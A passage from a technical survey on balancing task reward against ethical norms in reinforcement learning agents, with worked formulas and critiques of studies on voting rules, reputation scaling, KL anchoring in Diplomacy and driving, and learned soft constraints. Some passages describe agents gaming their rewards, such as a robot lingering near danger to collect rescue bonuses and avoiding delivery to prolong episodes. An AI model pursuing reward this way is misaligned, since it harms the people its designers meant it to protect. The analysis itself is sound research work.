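| Cap of 0.09 on average violations, mixing allowed | B in 90% of runs, C in 10% | 8.8 | −0.09 |
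| Strict priority | C | 7 | 0 |
| Variance voting, equal say | B | 9 | −0.1 |
| Nash voting, task has slightly more say | A | 10 | −1 |
| Nash voting, norm has slightly more say | C | 7 | 0 |

The constrained framing sets a cap on violations. Lowering the cap from 0.1 to 0 reduces task reward by 2 points, or 20 points per unit of violation. C also overtakes B at a weight of 20.

A cap can also apply to each run separately. B's norm value of −0.1 could mean a small breach in every run or a serious breach in one run out of ten. A weighted sum treats these as equivalent because it is linear, so combining the objectives before or after averaging over runs gives the same result. A cap of 0.1 on each run would allow the small breaches and rule out the serious one.

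Strict priority minimizes violations first and considers the task only to break ties. It would pick C even if C earned nothing. Ethical embedding produces the same choice with a weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that constrained decision processes, which use caps, can't express an ordering between objectives. In this example, though, a cap of zero also selects C. When no policy complies fully, none satisfies a cap of zero, but strict priority still picks the one with the fewest violations.

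The two objectives may also have no common scale, a problem that voting rules address. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, designed two such rules for agents that are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory's influence depends on its credence (how strongly the designer believes in it), not on the size of its rewards.

In variance voting, the agent subtracts the mean from each objective's values, divides by their standard deviation, and adds the results, weighted by its credence in each objective. If the four policies are treated as options in a single choice, the standard deviations are about 1.19 for the task and 0.41 for the norm. Equal credence in both objectives is then equivalent to a norm weight of 1.19/0.41, or about 2.9, so the agent picks B. It would need about 87% credence in the norm to pick C. Multiplying all the norm values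 by 100 wouldn't change the result, because their standard deviation would grow by the same factor.

However, the result can depend on options that the agent would never choose. Suppose a fifth policy has a task value of 0 and a norm value of −10. Adding it changes the standard deviations to about 3.5 and 3.9, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.9, and the agent switches from B to A. Ecoffet and Lehman found a similar effect in a simulated trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people toward one bystander. When they added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose, in many cases the agent did nothing instead of diverting the trolley.

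Nash voting treats each objective as an agent that learns to spend a fixed budget of votes to its own advantage. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting. But when there is only one choice to make, each objective spends its whole budget on the option that is best for it, so the objective with more weight decides and the agent never picks B. In a version of the trolley problem with a compromise option, Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, whereas variance voting chose it when the two theories had similar credence.

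### Making the task reward depend on reputation

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, combine written rules with norms learned from data. The agent can't break the written rules, because the system replaces any action they forbid with the nearest permitted one. It can break the learned norms, but doing so lowers its reputation, a number ρ between 0 and 1 that scales the task reward r:

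- If r is positive or zero, the agent receives ρ · r.
- If r is negative, it receives (2 − ρ) · r.

When the reputation ρ is 0, a reward of 100 becomes 0 and a penalty of 1 becomes 2. Reputation falls immediately after a violation, then rises by α · (e^ρ − 1) + 0.001 after each compliant step, up to a maximum of 1. A smaller α slows recovery and gives the norm more influence.

Because reputation multiplies the task reward, doubling every task reward leaves the best policy unchanged. With a weighted sum, the designer would also have to double w to keep the same best policy.

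Varys and colleagues first compared three paths in a small grid. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the norm is to stay off the lawn. The table gives the discounted return for each path.

| α | Steps to recover from ρ = 0 | Worst path | Milder violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
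| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The compliant path earns 67 at every setting, so a designer can keep lowering α until this path is best. The effect of a violation depends heavily on when it happens. At α = 1.6 the milder path loses almost nothing, probably because the agent regains its reputation before reaching the goal. An agent with a long walk after the lawn could cross the lawn and lose little reward.

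The second experiment used a traffic simulator in which a car crosses a junction and earns more for driving faster. The written rules covered speed limits and right of way, and the learned norm was a range of normal speeds. Varys and colleagues describe the training data as human, but they generated it with simulated drivers.

These drivers took between 217 and 225 time steps to cross. An agent with only the written rules took about 150 and accelerated abruptly. An agent with only the learned norm took about 160 and drove through the junction without stopping for other traffic. The combined agent averaged 225 at α = 0.1 but about 200 at α = 0.5 and α = 10. The results support keeping safety rules separate from learned norms, since the agent without enforced rules gave up safety for speed.

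The evidence that the combined agent drives like the demonstrators is weaker. Varys and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the agent's trajectories and the demonstrators' (p = 0.42) and treat this as proof that the two are indistinguishable. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and they had tried several values of α before finding one that matched. The method also accepts any lawful behavior in the data, however rare or antisocial. Varys and colleagues suggest that accounting for how often each behavior occurs, as Wu and Lin do, could help.

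### Reasons instead of a weight

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) proposes an agent that works out its obligations from explicit reasons, and compares it with ethical embedding. In the test environment, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and other people sometimes fall into the water and need rescuing.

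The reason-based agent learns rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and a ranking for cases where two rules conflict. It learns both from a moral judge, which was a program in these experiments. Each obligation then activates its own component. A rescue policy takes control when someone is in the water, and a filter blocks moves that would push someone off the bridge.

Dargasz also applied ethical embedding to this environment, using rewards for rescues and penalties for pushing. The required weight was 0.53 for the starting state alone but 3.56 for all states. The highest weight was needed in a state where the robot had almost completed its delivery and had to turn back to rescue someone. A weight that is sufficient at the start can therefore be too small in later states. Dargasz reports training with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum, and does not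 explain the difference.

The table gives results from 1,000 test episodes per agent.

| Agent | Deliveries | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical embedding | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Reason-based | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |

All 44 pushes happened in episodes where the agent's two obligations conflicted. It had learned from the judge to rank rescuing above not pushing, so it went straight to the person in the water. The embedding agent waited one step for the person on the bridge to move and still arrived in time. It could do this because it had learned the value of whole sequences of actions, including the effect of a short delay.

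The embedding agent made more rescues than the reason-based agent, but this is not clearly an advantage. It went to the dangerous spot and waited for someone to fall in, whereas the reason-based agent often finished its delivery first. A bonus for each rescue lets the agent gain reward from accidents. In another layout, the embedding agent avoided the delivery point, probably because delivering would have ended the episode before it could earn the bonus.

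The reason-based agent's fixed ranking also ignores probabilities. Dargasz placed the agent in the conflict situation 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues and pushed someone 456 times. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it made only 413 rescues and pushed someone 450 times. Dargasz defends the ranking by assuming that the judge doesn't know these probabilities, but acknowledges that the second result is harder to accept.

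Dargasz did not run ethical embedding in this random version, arguing that the method assumes each action has a single outcome and would lose its guarantee otherwise. This seems to be a limitation of the implementation, since the theorem allows for random outcomes and the Public Civility Game includes one.

Both agents put moral duties strictly before the task, and Dargasz questions whether this is always right. In one test, a person was in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agents could go straight to the person or deliver the package first by taking a slightly longer route. Both went straight to the person, although Dargasz considers the detour morally permissible. Under ethical embedding, discounting reduces the value of a rescue with every step of delay, so even a harmless detour makes a policy unethical by definition. To allow such detours, a designer could set a maximum delay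 for the rescue and let the agent pursue the task within that limit.

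## What happens when the norm side is learned from real people?

Nearly all the experiments so far have used a program or a hand-written rule in place of the people whose norms the agent was supposed to follow. Researchers in board games, driving and robotics have instead used records of what real people did. Most of them use anchoring, which keeps an agent statistically close to an imitation policy while it pursues reward. The records show what people usually do, which may reflect a norm, a convention that helps people coordinate, or only a habit.

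### The policy that anchoring produces

Write τ(a) for the probability that the imitation policy gives to action a in some state, and Q(a) for the value the agent expects from taking it. An anchored agent picks its own probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

A large λ keeps the agent close to people, and at λ = 0 only reward counts. Adding a little probability to action a changes this total at the rate Q(a) − λ · ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. At the best policy, the rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Solving for π(a) gives

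π(a) = τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value.

Suppose people violate a norm 2% of the time in some state, and violating it gains 2 units of value. At λ = 1, the violation gets a score of 0.02 · e² ≈ 0.148 and compliance gets 0.98, so the agent violates the norm about 13% of the time. At λ = 0.25, the violation's score rises to 0.02 · e⁸ ≈ 59.6, and the agent violates the norm about 98% of the time.

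If a violation increases reward at all, the anchored agent commits it more often than people do, however large λ is. The gain in reward needed to make the agent commit a violation frequently also grows slowly as the violation becomes rarer among people. If people violate the norm with probability p, the agent does so half the time once the gain reaches λ · ln((1 − p)/p), which is 3.9λ when p is 2% and 9.2λ when p is 0.01%. A violation that is 200 times rarer among people therefore needs only 2.4 times the gain to reach the same frequency in the agent.

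The human policy bans an action only if it gives that action a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Imitation policies are usually neural networks that give every action at least a tiny probability, so a designer who wants a ban has to add it separately. A zero in the raw records may mean only that nobody was ever in that situation.

### Diplomacy: a strong player that still resembles people

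In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's move, so winning almost always takes cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. If all seven are equally good, each averages a score of 1/7, or 14.3%.

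Agents that train only against copies of themselves tend to do badly here, because they settle on conventions that people don't share. To correct this, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained an imitation policy on human games. On each turn, their agent samples up to 30 likely actions per player from this policy, estimates how good the outcomes would be, and repeatedly adjusts every player's probabilities until they approach the anchored form above.

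The agent's strength was its score against six copies of the imitation policy, over 700 games. Its resemblance to people was how often its most probable orders matched what people had done in 226 other games. With an anchor strength of λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. In a separate test with a mixed pool of agents, its average score was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar agent without an anchor and 7.9% for the imitation policy. Mild anchoring therefore did not reduce reward in this game.

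If value is the expected share of the final score, the formula multiplies the odds of an action that adds one percentage point by e^0.1, or about 1.1, at λ = 0.1, and by e^10, or about 22,000, at λ = 0.001. The agent with λ = 0.001 therefore follows people mainly when its options are almost equally good. But it still chooses among the 30 sampled actions, which excludes most actions that people would never play. The agents without an anchor had the same restriction, so the comparison understates how much human data contributed.

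Jacob and colleagues also proved that the agent's long-run divergence from the imitation policy is at most about D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, the divergence can be as high as about 10. An agent could stay within that limit while always playing an action that people choose once in 22,000 times, so the theorem does little to rule out any particular rare action.

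In chess and Go, search anchored to an imitation model predicted human moves more accurately than the imitation model alone, and it also played better. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for strong chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals, and the anchored search won more than 85% of its games against the imitation model. Strong players plan ahead, and a model that copies moves without planning misses part of what they do. Winning and matching human moves conflicted only when the anchor became weak.

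### A tournament against people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the anchor into self-play training and tested the result on live opponents. Their agent, Diplodocus, models players as differing in how closely they follow the imitation policy, so during planning it draws a λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 for each player. It chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to vary its openings.

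The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. In each game, one agent played with six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The table shows average scores with one standard error. The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different values of λ.

| Player | Games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% |
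| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot (trained to beat the imitation policy) | 50 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA (self-play without human data) | 50 | 13% ± 3% |
| Highest-rated person with at least five games | 13 | 25% ± 6% |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, or that it is clearly better than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

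These records contain conventions of play but don't label any move as wrong, and neither Diplomacy study counted violations. Diplodocus also uses the human data mostly to predict other players, and the data barely constrains its own moves. Suppose people betray an ally 2% of the time in some position. At λ = 0.0001, Diplodocus would be as likely to betray as not if betrayal raised its expected score by 0.04 percentage points. An agent can be a good partner because it predicts people well, even if very little stops it from betraying them when that would raise its score.

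### Driving with the divergence reversed

Driving records reflect norms more closely, since drivers keep their distance and give way partly because they should. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) describes an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of real driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of short traffic scenes. Agents then learned in a simulator where copies of one policy controlled all the cars. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination, and the reward included no rules of the road. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road.

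Their penalty is KL(τ‖π) instead of KL(π‖τ), which averages over what people do rather than what the agent does. The best policy for value minus λ times this penalty has a different form:

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (μ − Q(a))

where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both versions to the norm that people violate 2% of the time for a gain of 2.

| λ | Agent violates, with KL(π‖τ) | Agent violates, with KL(τ‖π) |
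|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 13% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 88% |

The reversed penalty becomes infinite if the agent never does something that people sometimes do, so the agent always keeps some of people's usual behavior. The penalty is much weaker against actions that people avoid. The formula above covers only actions that people sometimes take, and the agent is no longer barred from actions that people never take. If nobody ever violated the norm in this example, the agent would still violate it half the time at λ = 1.

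Cornelisse and Vinitsky gave the penalty a weight of 0.06 and the reward objective 0.94. To approximate human partners, they put one simulated car among recorded drivers. The table gives results for 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Reward only | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
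| Anchored | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The anchored agent reached its goal more often than the reward-only agent and had about half as many collisions. When copies of the same policy drove together on the training scenes, both agents reached about 93% of their goals, so the anchor helped mainly with human partners. The 3% collision rate in the abstract comes from this easier setting.

The anchor also passed on some errors. The reconstructed human actions were noisy, and replaying them sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time. Reinforcement learning corrected most of this, but cars left the road more often as the anchor became stronger.

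### How little human driving is enough

*SPACeR* (2025), one of several later projects that extend the method, penalizes KL(π‖τ), as in Diplomacy, and adds a reward for actions that are likely under its human reference model. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that this reference model learned from the whole Waymo dataset of about 500,000 scenes. SPACeR's training also included recorded pedestrians and cyclists, which makes it hard to isolate the anchor's contribution.

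Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents on 20 billion simulated steps and varied only the amount of human driving data used to train the anchor. They kept the reversed penalty from the 2024 study. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table shows how the agents did among recorded road users in 10,000 new scenes. A collision counts as at-fault if the agent caused it, which excludes cases where a recorded car hit the agent from behind.

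| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little difference. With only ten minutes, total collisions rose. Every agent anchored to human data left the road about twice as often as the agent trained without it. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, although it matched human driving records more closely than any anchored agent did.

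Collisions were also milder with an anchor. About 1 of the 62 at-fault collisions involved a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, the level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with about 50 of 213 without an anchor.

The main drawback was that anchored agents drove more slowly, taking 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the others. This hardly affected the score, because a late arrival earns almost as much reward as an early one. If the reward depended more on speed, it would conflict with the anchor much more, and the designer would have to choose λ more carefully.

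The videos show anchored cars keeping larger gaps, yielding at intersections and not cutting in. Many people would call these norms, and some are law. But the records don't separate them from driving habits, and the penalty treats an unusual steering angle the same as a failure to yield. Both driving studies measured collisions and resemblance to recorded drivers, but not broken traffic rules. They also used recorded drivers who couldn't react to the agent, so neither study shows how live drivers would respond.

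Driving conventions also vary between places, so an anchor trained in one city may work poorly in another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a driving policy to a new city.

### A robot study that loosens the limit where people vary

A single λ applies the same pressure in every state, although people are more consistent in some states than in others. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) let the pressure vary by state. They trained robot arms on eight tasks, such as closing a trash bin, inserting a USB plug and hanging a decorative knot on a hook. A person gave 20 demonstrations of each task and could take over the arm during training.

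Their method starts from a limit, applied in every state, on the KL divergence between the robot's policy and a model of the person's actions. Suppose both are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart. The divergence is then d²/(2σ²), so a limit of 2 allows d to be as large as 2σ. The robot's average action may therefore differ from the person's by up to 0.1 where the standard deviation is 0.05, and by up to 0.6 where it is 0.3.

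Because the divergence has no upper bound and is difficult to optimize, Zhao and colleagues instead limited the squared distance between the robot's average action and the person's during training. The limit is higher when the person's actions vary more. A neural network sets a weight for each state that balances imitation against reward, with higher values favoring imitation. The weight rises while the distance exceeds the limit and falls once it is back within it. In the cabinet-opening task, the average weight rose above 1 at first and later settled around 0.3, so the robot began by mostly imitating and then relied more on reward.

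In the knot-hanging task, this robot reached a 100% success rate after 60 minutes of training. A robot that only imitated the operators fell to 40% as the operators added more flawed interventions, and two other reinforcement learning methods never completed the task on their own. On the trash-bin task, a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5 improved just as quickly at first, but its performance later dropped. Without imitation, the robot reached similar final performance about 13 minutes later. These experiments are small, and each final success rate comes from only 15 trials.

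The interventions teach a motor skill rather than a social norm or a convention between players, but the rule for setting the weight could still be useful for norms. Ethics shaping can turn a 52–48 split between harmless choices into near-certainty, whereas this method would give the agent more freedom to choose between them. People's actions vary when several choices are fine, but also when people disagree or a task is difficult, so the method could loosen the limit in the wrong place. For example, someone steering around an accident may act erratically, yet a violation there could be especially serious.

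### Pedestrians, vehicles and rewards based on coordination

The studies above use human data to predict actions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, instead looked for features that separate good interactions from bad ones and turned these into rewards. They recorded 96 participants playing 3,456 short games in pairs. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle approaching the same crossing. Each began with 50 points and lost points for changing speed. The first to cross gained 50 points. After a collision, the vehicle's player scored −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

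Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the players' combined score and identified three principles behind the successful ones:

- **Outcome predictability.** It becomes clear early who will go first. They measure the uncertainty by the entropy of a neural network's predictions about the outcome.
- **Value alignment.** One player presses ahead while the other yields. Each player gets an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and the two angles should add up to about 90°.
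- **Advantage awareness.** The player in the better position goes first.

They then trained two agents by reinforcement learning, both starting from a policy that imitated human decisions. The first received rewards based on the game's score. The second also received a reward for raising the two players' combined expected score, and penalties for prolonged uncertainty and for angles that didn't add up to 90°. By the end of training, the estimated collision probability was about 0.15 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second.

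This comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm rewards. The second agent also had twice the penalty for collision risk (0.030 against 0.015) and a smaller reward for making progress, and both changes would make it more cautious even without the new terms. The collision probability comes from a network whose predictions feed into the reward, so it partly measures how well the agent optimized that reward. The text lists advantage awareness among the rewards, but the formula has no separate term for it.

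A simulated tournament gives better evidence, because it used actual scores. In 1,000 games against each of the other policies, the second agent had the highest average score for itself and the highest combined score. The first agent also earned a fairly high score for itself, but its opponents did worse. Following the coordination principles therefore did not reduce reward, which makes sense in a game where a collision heavily penalizes both players.

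This reward-trained agent never played against people. The live tests used policies that copied a language model under four prompts. With the prompt that explained the three principles, the combined score was 43% higher than in games between two people, and nearly four times the score with a policy based on a plain description of the game. These results support the principles, but not this way of building them into a reward.

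Yang and colleagues call the principles social norms, but the data mainly show a convention for deciding who goes first, since the researchers judged success by points and did not examine what players owed each other. Even when neither side had a head start, the vehicle usually crossed first, which they attribute to the pedestrian's higher collision penalty. In much of real traffic, vehicles must yield at marked crossings because the pedestrian would be the one hurt. An agent that learned the study's pattern as a norm would expect the more vulnerable person to give way.

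In the same study, an imitation policy trained only on the best games did worse than one trained on all of them, probably because the best games contain no examples of recovering from a bad start. A norm policy trained only on flawless conduct could likewise fail to learn how to recover from a mistake.

### Text games: judging actions instead of copying them

A norm model can also learn from people's judgments of actions. Labelers say directly what is wrong, so the model doesn't have to separate norms from habits. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) took this approach and introduced 25 text adventure games with labels for harmful and helpful actions. It used a classifier trained on human moral judgments of short everyday scenarios. When the classifier rated an action as wrong, the agent subtracted a fixed amount from that action's Q-value. The paper reported less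 immoral behavior without a substantial loss of game progress.

This filter is closely related to anchoring. If an agent picks actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), subtracting a penalty c from an action's Q-value multiplies its odds relative to the other actions by e^(−c/λ). With λ = 1, a penalty of 5 lowers those odds by a factor of about 148. Anchoring to an imitation policy that made the action rarer by the same factor would have the same effect. As with anchoring, a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

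Mujtaba and colleagues also used a classifier in the run-time blending they tested in the MACHIAVELLI games, but they averaged its probabilities with those of the reward policy. Compared with using reward alone, the even blend (α = 0.5) reduced killings by about 38% and points by 47%, while full norm control (α = 1) reduced killings by about 69% and points by 60%. The point reductions are averages over agents steered on different attributes.

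Averaging is a weak way to prevent a particular action, since an even blend can at most halve the reward policy's probability of taking it. Multiplying the probabilities, as Griffith and colleagues did, is much stricter, and anchoring does the same when λ matches the randomness of the reward policy. If the reward policy gives a harmful action a probability of 0.8 and the norm model gives it 0.001, multiplying reduces it to 0.004. But if the classifier wrongly gives a harmless action a probability of 0.001, the agent will almost never take that action either.

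## Can the trade-off itself be learned from people?

Most of the designs so far leave the designer to decide how much weight to give the norm relative to reward. Ethical embedding calculates this weight, but only after the designer has decided that the norm always comes first. People often make such trade-offs, for example when they break the speed limit to reach a hospital, so researchers have tried to infer the weight from what people do or say they prefer. The experiments below again used programs in place of people.

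### Penalties in units of task reward

A soft constraint penalizes something rather than forbidding it, as a hard constraint would. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) start from a task whose reward the designer already knows. Their algorithm searches for penalties that would explain why demonstrators did not take the most rewarding route. A penalty can apply to a place, a move or a feature such as the color of a cell.

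The method assumes that demonstrators choose a route with probability roughly proportional to e raised to the route's total reward. As in the Pac-Man experiment, the algorithm adjusts its weights until the predicted features match those in the demonstrations. So if demonstrators enter blue cells less often than predicted, the penalty on those cells rises.

Suppose the shortest route crosses a blue cell, and a detour scores 8 points lower. With a penalty of p on blue, the predicted odds of taking the detour are e^(p − 8) to 1.

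| Demonstrators who take the detour | Penalty that fits best |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 |
| 90% | 10.2 |
| 99% | 12.6 |
| 99.9% | 14.9 |

Because the calculation includes the task's reward, the penalties come out in the same units, and the designer needs no separate weight and no rescaling like that in the Pac-Man experiment. A penalty of 10.2, for example, means that avoiding blue is worth losing about 10 points on a detour. But if every demonstrator takes the detour, a larger penalty always fits slightly better than a smaller one, so the data show only that the penalty is well above 8.

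Glazier and colleagues tested the method on 9 by 9 grids where a straight step loses 4 points, reaching the goal earns 10 and breaking a constraint loses 50. The demonstrations were simulated. With 100 of them, the algorithm almost never found a constraint that didn't exist. Glazier and colleagues did not count missed constraints, because demonstrations can't show that a cell is forbidden if no sensible route would pass through it anyway.

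They then rearranged the grid and supplied 50 new demonstrations. An agent that started with the penalties from the old grid learned faster, earned more reward and matched the new demonstrations more closely than one that started from scratch. The test covers only a change in layout, because the actual penalties for steps and violations were the same in both grids.

### One decision, step by step

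*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), by the same six researchers, adds an orchestrator based on multi-alternative decision field theory. The reward policy maximizes only the task reward, while the norm policy maximizes the task reward minus the learned penalties. The orchestrator treats each policy's action probabilities as ratings of the available moves.

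At each moment of a decision, the orchestrator attends to only one set of ratings, which it picks at random with probabilities set by the designer. A move's valence is its rating minus the average rating of the other moves. Here is an invented choice between three moves:

| Move | Rating for the goal | Rating for the constraint | Valence, attending to the goal | Valence, attending to the constraint |
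|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through a penalized area | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.40 | −0.35 |
| Along its edge | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Wide detour | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.35 | +0.25 |

Each move's preference starts at zero. At every step, the orchestrator keeps 90% of the old preference (the value used in the paper's illustration) and adds the new valence. In the full model, similar moves also weaken each other slightly, but this example ignores that effect.

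| Step | Attention on | Straight through | Along the edge | Wide detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| 2 | Constraint | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| 3 | Goal | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| 4 | Constraint | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| 5 | Constraint | −0.33 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

An agent that stops deliberating after three steps goes straight through, and one that stops after five goes along the edge. If a sixth step went to the constraint, the detour would become the preferred option. The same agent can choose differently in the same position, depending on where its attention happens to go.

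Psychologists use the theory to model effects such as the compromise effect, in which people favor a middle option over two extremes. The 2021 paper gives an example with three moves rated 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the goal and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the constraint. A weighted average can never make the middle move the most likely one, and the paper claims that decision field theory can. But under its printed equations, the middle move's valence is always zero and the influences of the two extremes on it cancel out, so one of the extremes is practically always ahead. For the middle move to come out ahead, the equations seem to need an addition, such as random noise in the valences.

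The main experiment used 100 random grids, with demonstrations from a planner that had access to the true penalties. Decision field theory did better than the weighted average on path length, penalties and violations, but these results appear only in graphs, so the size of the advantage is unclear. It also matched the demonstrations more closely, especially when the constraint had most of the weight. The paper's explanation is that averaging dilutes the constraint.

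Much of the difference could have a simpler explanation, which is how each method picks its move. The weighted average draws its move at random from the averaged probabilities, while decision field theory takes the move that is ahead. In the example above, with all attention on the constraint, decision field theory always takes the detour. The weighted average takes it only half the time, and 10% of the time it goes straight through. An orchestrator that always took the move with the highest weighted average would have been a fairer comparison. The paper's third orchestrator takes the move with the highest Q-value in either policy, so it should nearly always follow the reward policy, because penalties can only lower Q-values.

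The agent also has two trade-offs, only one of which it learned. The norm policy already reflects how much task reward the demonstrators would give up to follow a norm, because its penalties are in units of task reward. The attention weights add a second trade-off, which the researchers set by hand, trying eleven values. They had a method for inferring these weights from observed choices, but used it only to show that decision field theory can imitate a weighted average. The demonstrations came from a planner with no human quirks, so "human-like" in the title refers to the psychological model, not the data.

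### Deciding when to think harder

Several of these researchers later developed SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), an architecture outlined in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021). It borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick intuition and slow reasoning. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a grid. A fast solver proposes the move that has worked best in the past, and a supervising module either accepts it or calls a slow solver, which uses decision field theory. The module's choice depends on the fast solver's confidence, the reward so far and the time left. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) applies the same architecture to planning problems.

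Fixed rules set the slow solver's attention weights. In one version, the solver attends to the constraints only after the agent has broken many of them. Ganapini and colleagues found that the combined system's paths were closer to "human-like" paths than the fast solver's were. But the slow solver generated those "human-like" paths, so they were partly comparing the combined system with one of its own components.

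The later version by Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), adds a risk-aversion setting between 0 and 1. These are averages over 10 grids with 500 paths each:

| Risk aversion | Violations per path | Reward | Moves by the slow solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | −201 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.94 | −121 | 34% |

The reward here includes a 50-point penalty for each violation, so it rises as violations fall. At the lowest setting, the combined system earned hardly any more than the slow solver alone, which earned −208. Although SOFAI learns when a decision needs more thought, a designer still chooses how much weight to give violations.

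### Weights for norms written in logic

Some norms concern a whole sequence of actions, such as returning what one borrows. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) expresses norms in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The borrowing norm becomes "always, if the agent borrows something, it eventually returns it". The designer lists the norms, and the algorithm infers their relative weights from how a demonstrator behaves when the norms conflict.

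Kasenberg and Scheutz measure a violation by the fewest time steps that would have to be deleted from the record to make it comply, with later steps counting less. If the norm is to stay out of a bad cell and the agent is there at steps 2 and 3, the violation score with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 is 0.9² + 0.9³, or about 1.54. The ideal agent minimizes the weighted sum of these scores. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that how serious a real moral violation is probably doesn't depend mainly on how long it lasts.

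The inference runs in four steps:

1. In each state that the demonstrator visited, give equal probability to every action it took there at least once.
2. For a candidate set of weights, calculate a nearly ideal policy that gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−β · cost), with β set to 150.
3. Measure the relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) of the observed policy from the nearly ideal one, and add it up along the demonstrator's path, discounting later steps.
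4. Adjust the weights to reduce this total, keeping them non-negative with a sum of 1.

The first step assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. One lapse in a hundred visits counts as much as the 99 compliant choices, whereas ethics shaping would give it almost no weight.

The test used a 3 by 3 grid with one good cell and one bad cell on the direct path to it. One norm required always being in the good cell, and the other required never being in the bad cell. A program supplied ten episodes of ten steps for each of four pairs of weights.

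| Demonstrator's behavior | True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| Goes through the center | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| Goes along the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

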